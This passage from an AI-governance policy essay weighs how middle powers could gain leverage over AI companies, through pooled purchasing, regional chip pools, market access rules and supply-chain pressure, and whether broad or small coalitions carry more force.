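Middle powers could *pool their purchases*. If an AI company earns 1% of its revenue from each of 20 countries, the 20 together could threaten to withdraw 20% of its revenue, while one alone could threaten only 1%. They could demand outside audits and advance notice before any change in service. Pooling is a realistic way to win ordinary contract terms, although the company could break up the group by offering a few members a better price. No contract would have overridden the American order of June 2026, so buyers would also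 need some capacity of their own.

Participants at the Barbados summit proposed such capacity as shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A pool of 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, excluding buildings and electricity. If fifteen countries shared the cost, each would pay about $21 million. The pool would have less than 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but it could run about 1,250 copies of a model that needs eight chips. It could also reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, so a pool meant to reduce dependence would need the same inspections as any other large data centre.

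The EU can already *withhold market access*. Smaller countries have little leverage alone, but they could adopt the same rules and recognise one another's tests. A company that failed a test in one member country would then lose customers in all of them. This threat would work best against companies that need revenue, and less well against one that expected its next model to make it dominant.

The strongest threat would be to withhold parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands makes the essential lithography machines, South Korea makes much of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies important materials. Any one of them could seriously disrupt chip production without a large coalition, but a country acting alone would face most of the retaliation, and all three rely on the United States for their defence. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China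 at Washington's urging. Similar restrictions against the United States seem unlikely except in an extreme emergency. They would also take effect slowly, because data centres would keep the chips they already had.

*A third group of suppliers* could give buyers an alternative to American and Chinese AI. Several middle powers have model developers, including Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Sakana AI in Japan, and a jointly owned laboratory could add another. The Carnegie Endowment expects American technology to face homegrown competition as countries such as India pursue their own AI. Such a group could realistically supply models that are good enough for hospitals, schools and government offices. It is much less likely to compete at the frontier, since most of its chips would still come from American companies.

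Many middle powers have kept their options open by joining several coalitions. Kazakhstan belongs to WAICO and signed the Nordic appeal. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Nordic appeal and the San Francisco Declaration, while Britain and Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration and the Paris Call. This lets them be heard in more places, but governments that want to stay on good terms with everyone will find it hard to carry out threats.

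### Wide membership or real force

A common claim is that wide membership makes an arrangement legitimate but weak. This is to be expected because a treaty binds only the states that accept it, and full agreement becomes less likely as more states are involved. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a treaty, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 14%. The General Assembly can act by vote instead, but governments tolerate being outvoted there largely because its resolutions on such matters don't bind them.

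The record of 2026 supports the claim that UN bodies are weak, but not that smaller groups are stronger. The Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration have few members and are just as weak. The EU has more members than either and much more force, because its governments had already accepted common courts and majority voting on many subjects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also combines nearly universal membership with inspections. An arrangement's force seems to depend on what its members have agreed to give up, so even a small group will be weak if its members give up nothing.

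Defenders of small clubs reply that these groups can start quickly and add members later. Pax Silica grew from seven countries to 25 in eight months, and the Paris Call gained three in about a day. But these countries joined declarations that required little of them. When Pax Silica produced a more specific text in San Francisco, only ten participants signed at first. Others may sign later, or Washington may not have invited them yet.

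The EU shows that a club can grow without becoming weaker. It began with the six countries of the Coal and Steel Community, and each newcomer had to adopt the existing laws before joining. Countries accepted this because access to the common market was so valuable. A testing club could offer similar access by letting a model approved in one member country be sold in all of them. However, the EU's growth took more than half a century, and AI may develop too quickly for a club to expand that slowly.

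Clubs built around one superpower may also stop growing when they reach the other's partners. Coalitions led by middle powers avoid this problem, but they include neither superpower. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that President Trump's agreement with technology executives in September relied mainly on self-regulation. Even if the Paris Call included every country except the United States and China, its members would have less than a fifth of the AI compute sold since 2022. Unless the United States signed, they could influence American developers only through laws like the EU's, and only while those developers wanted to sell to them.
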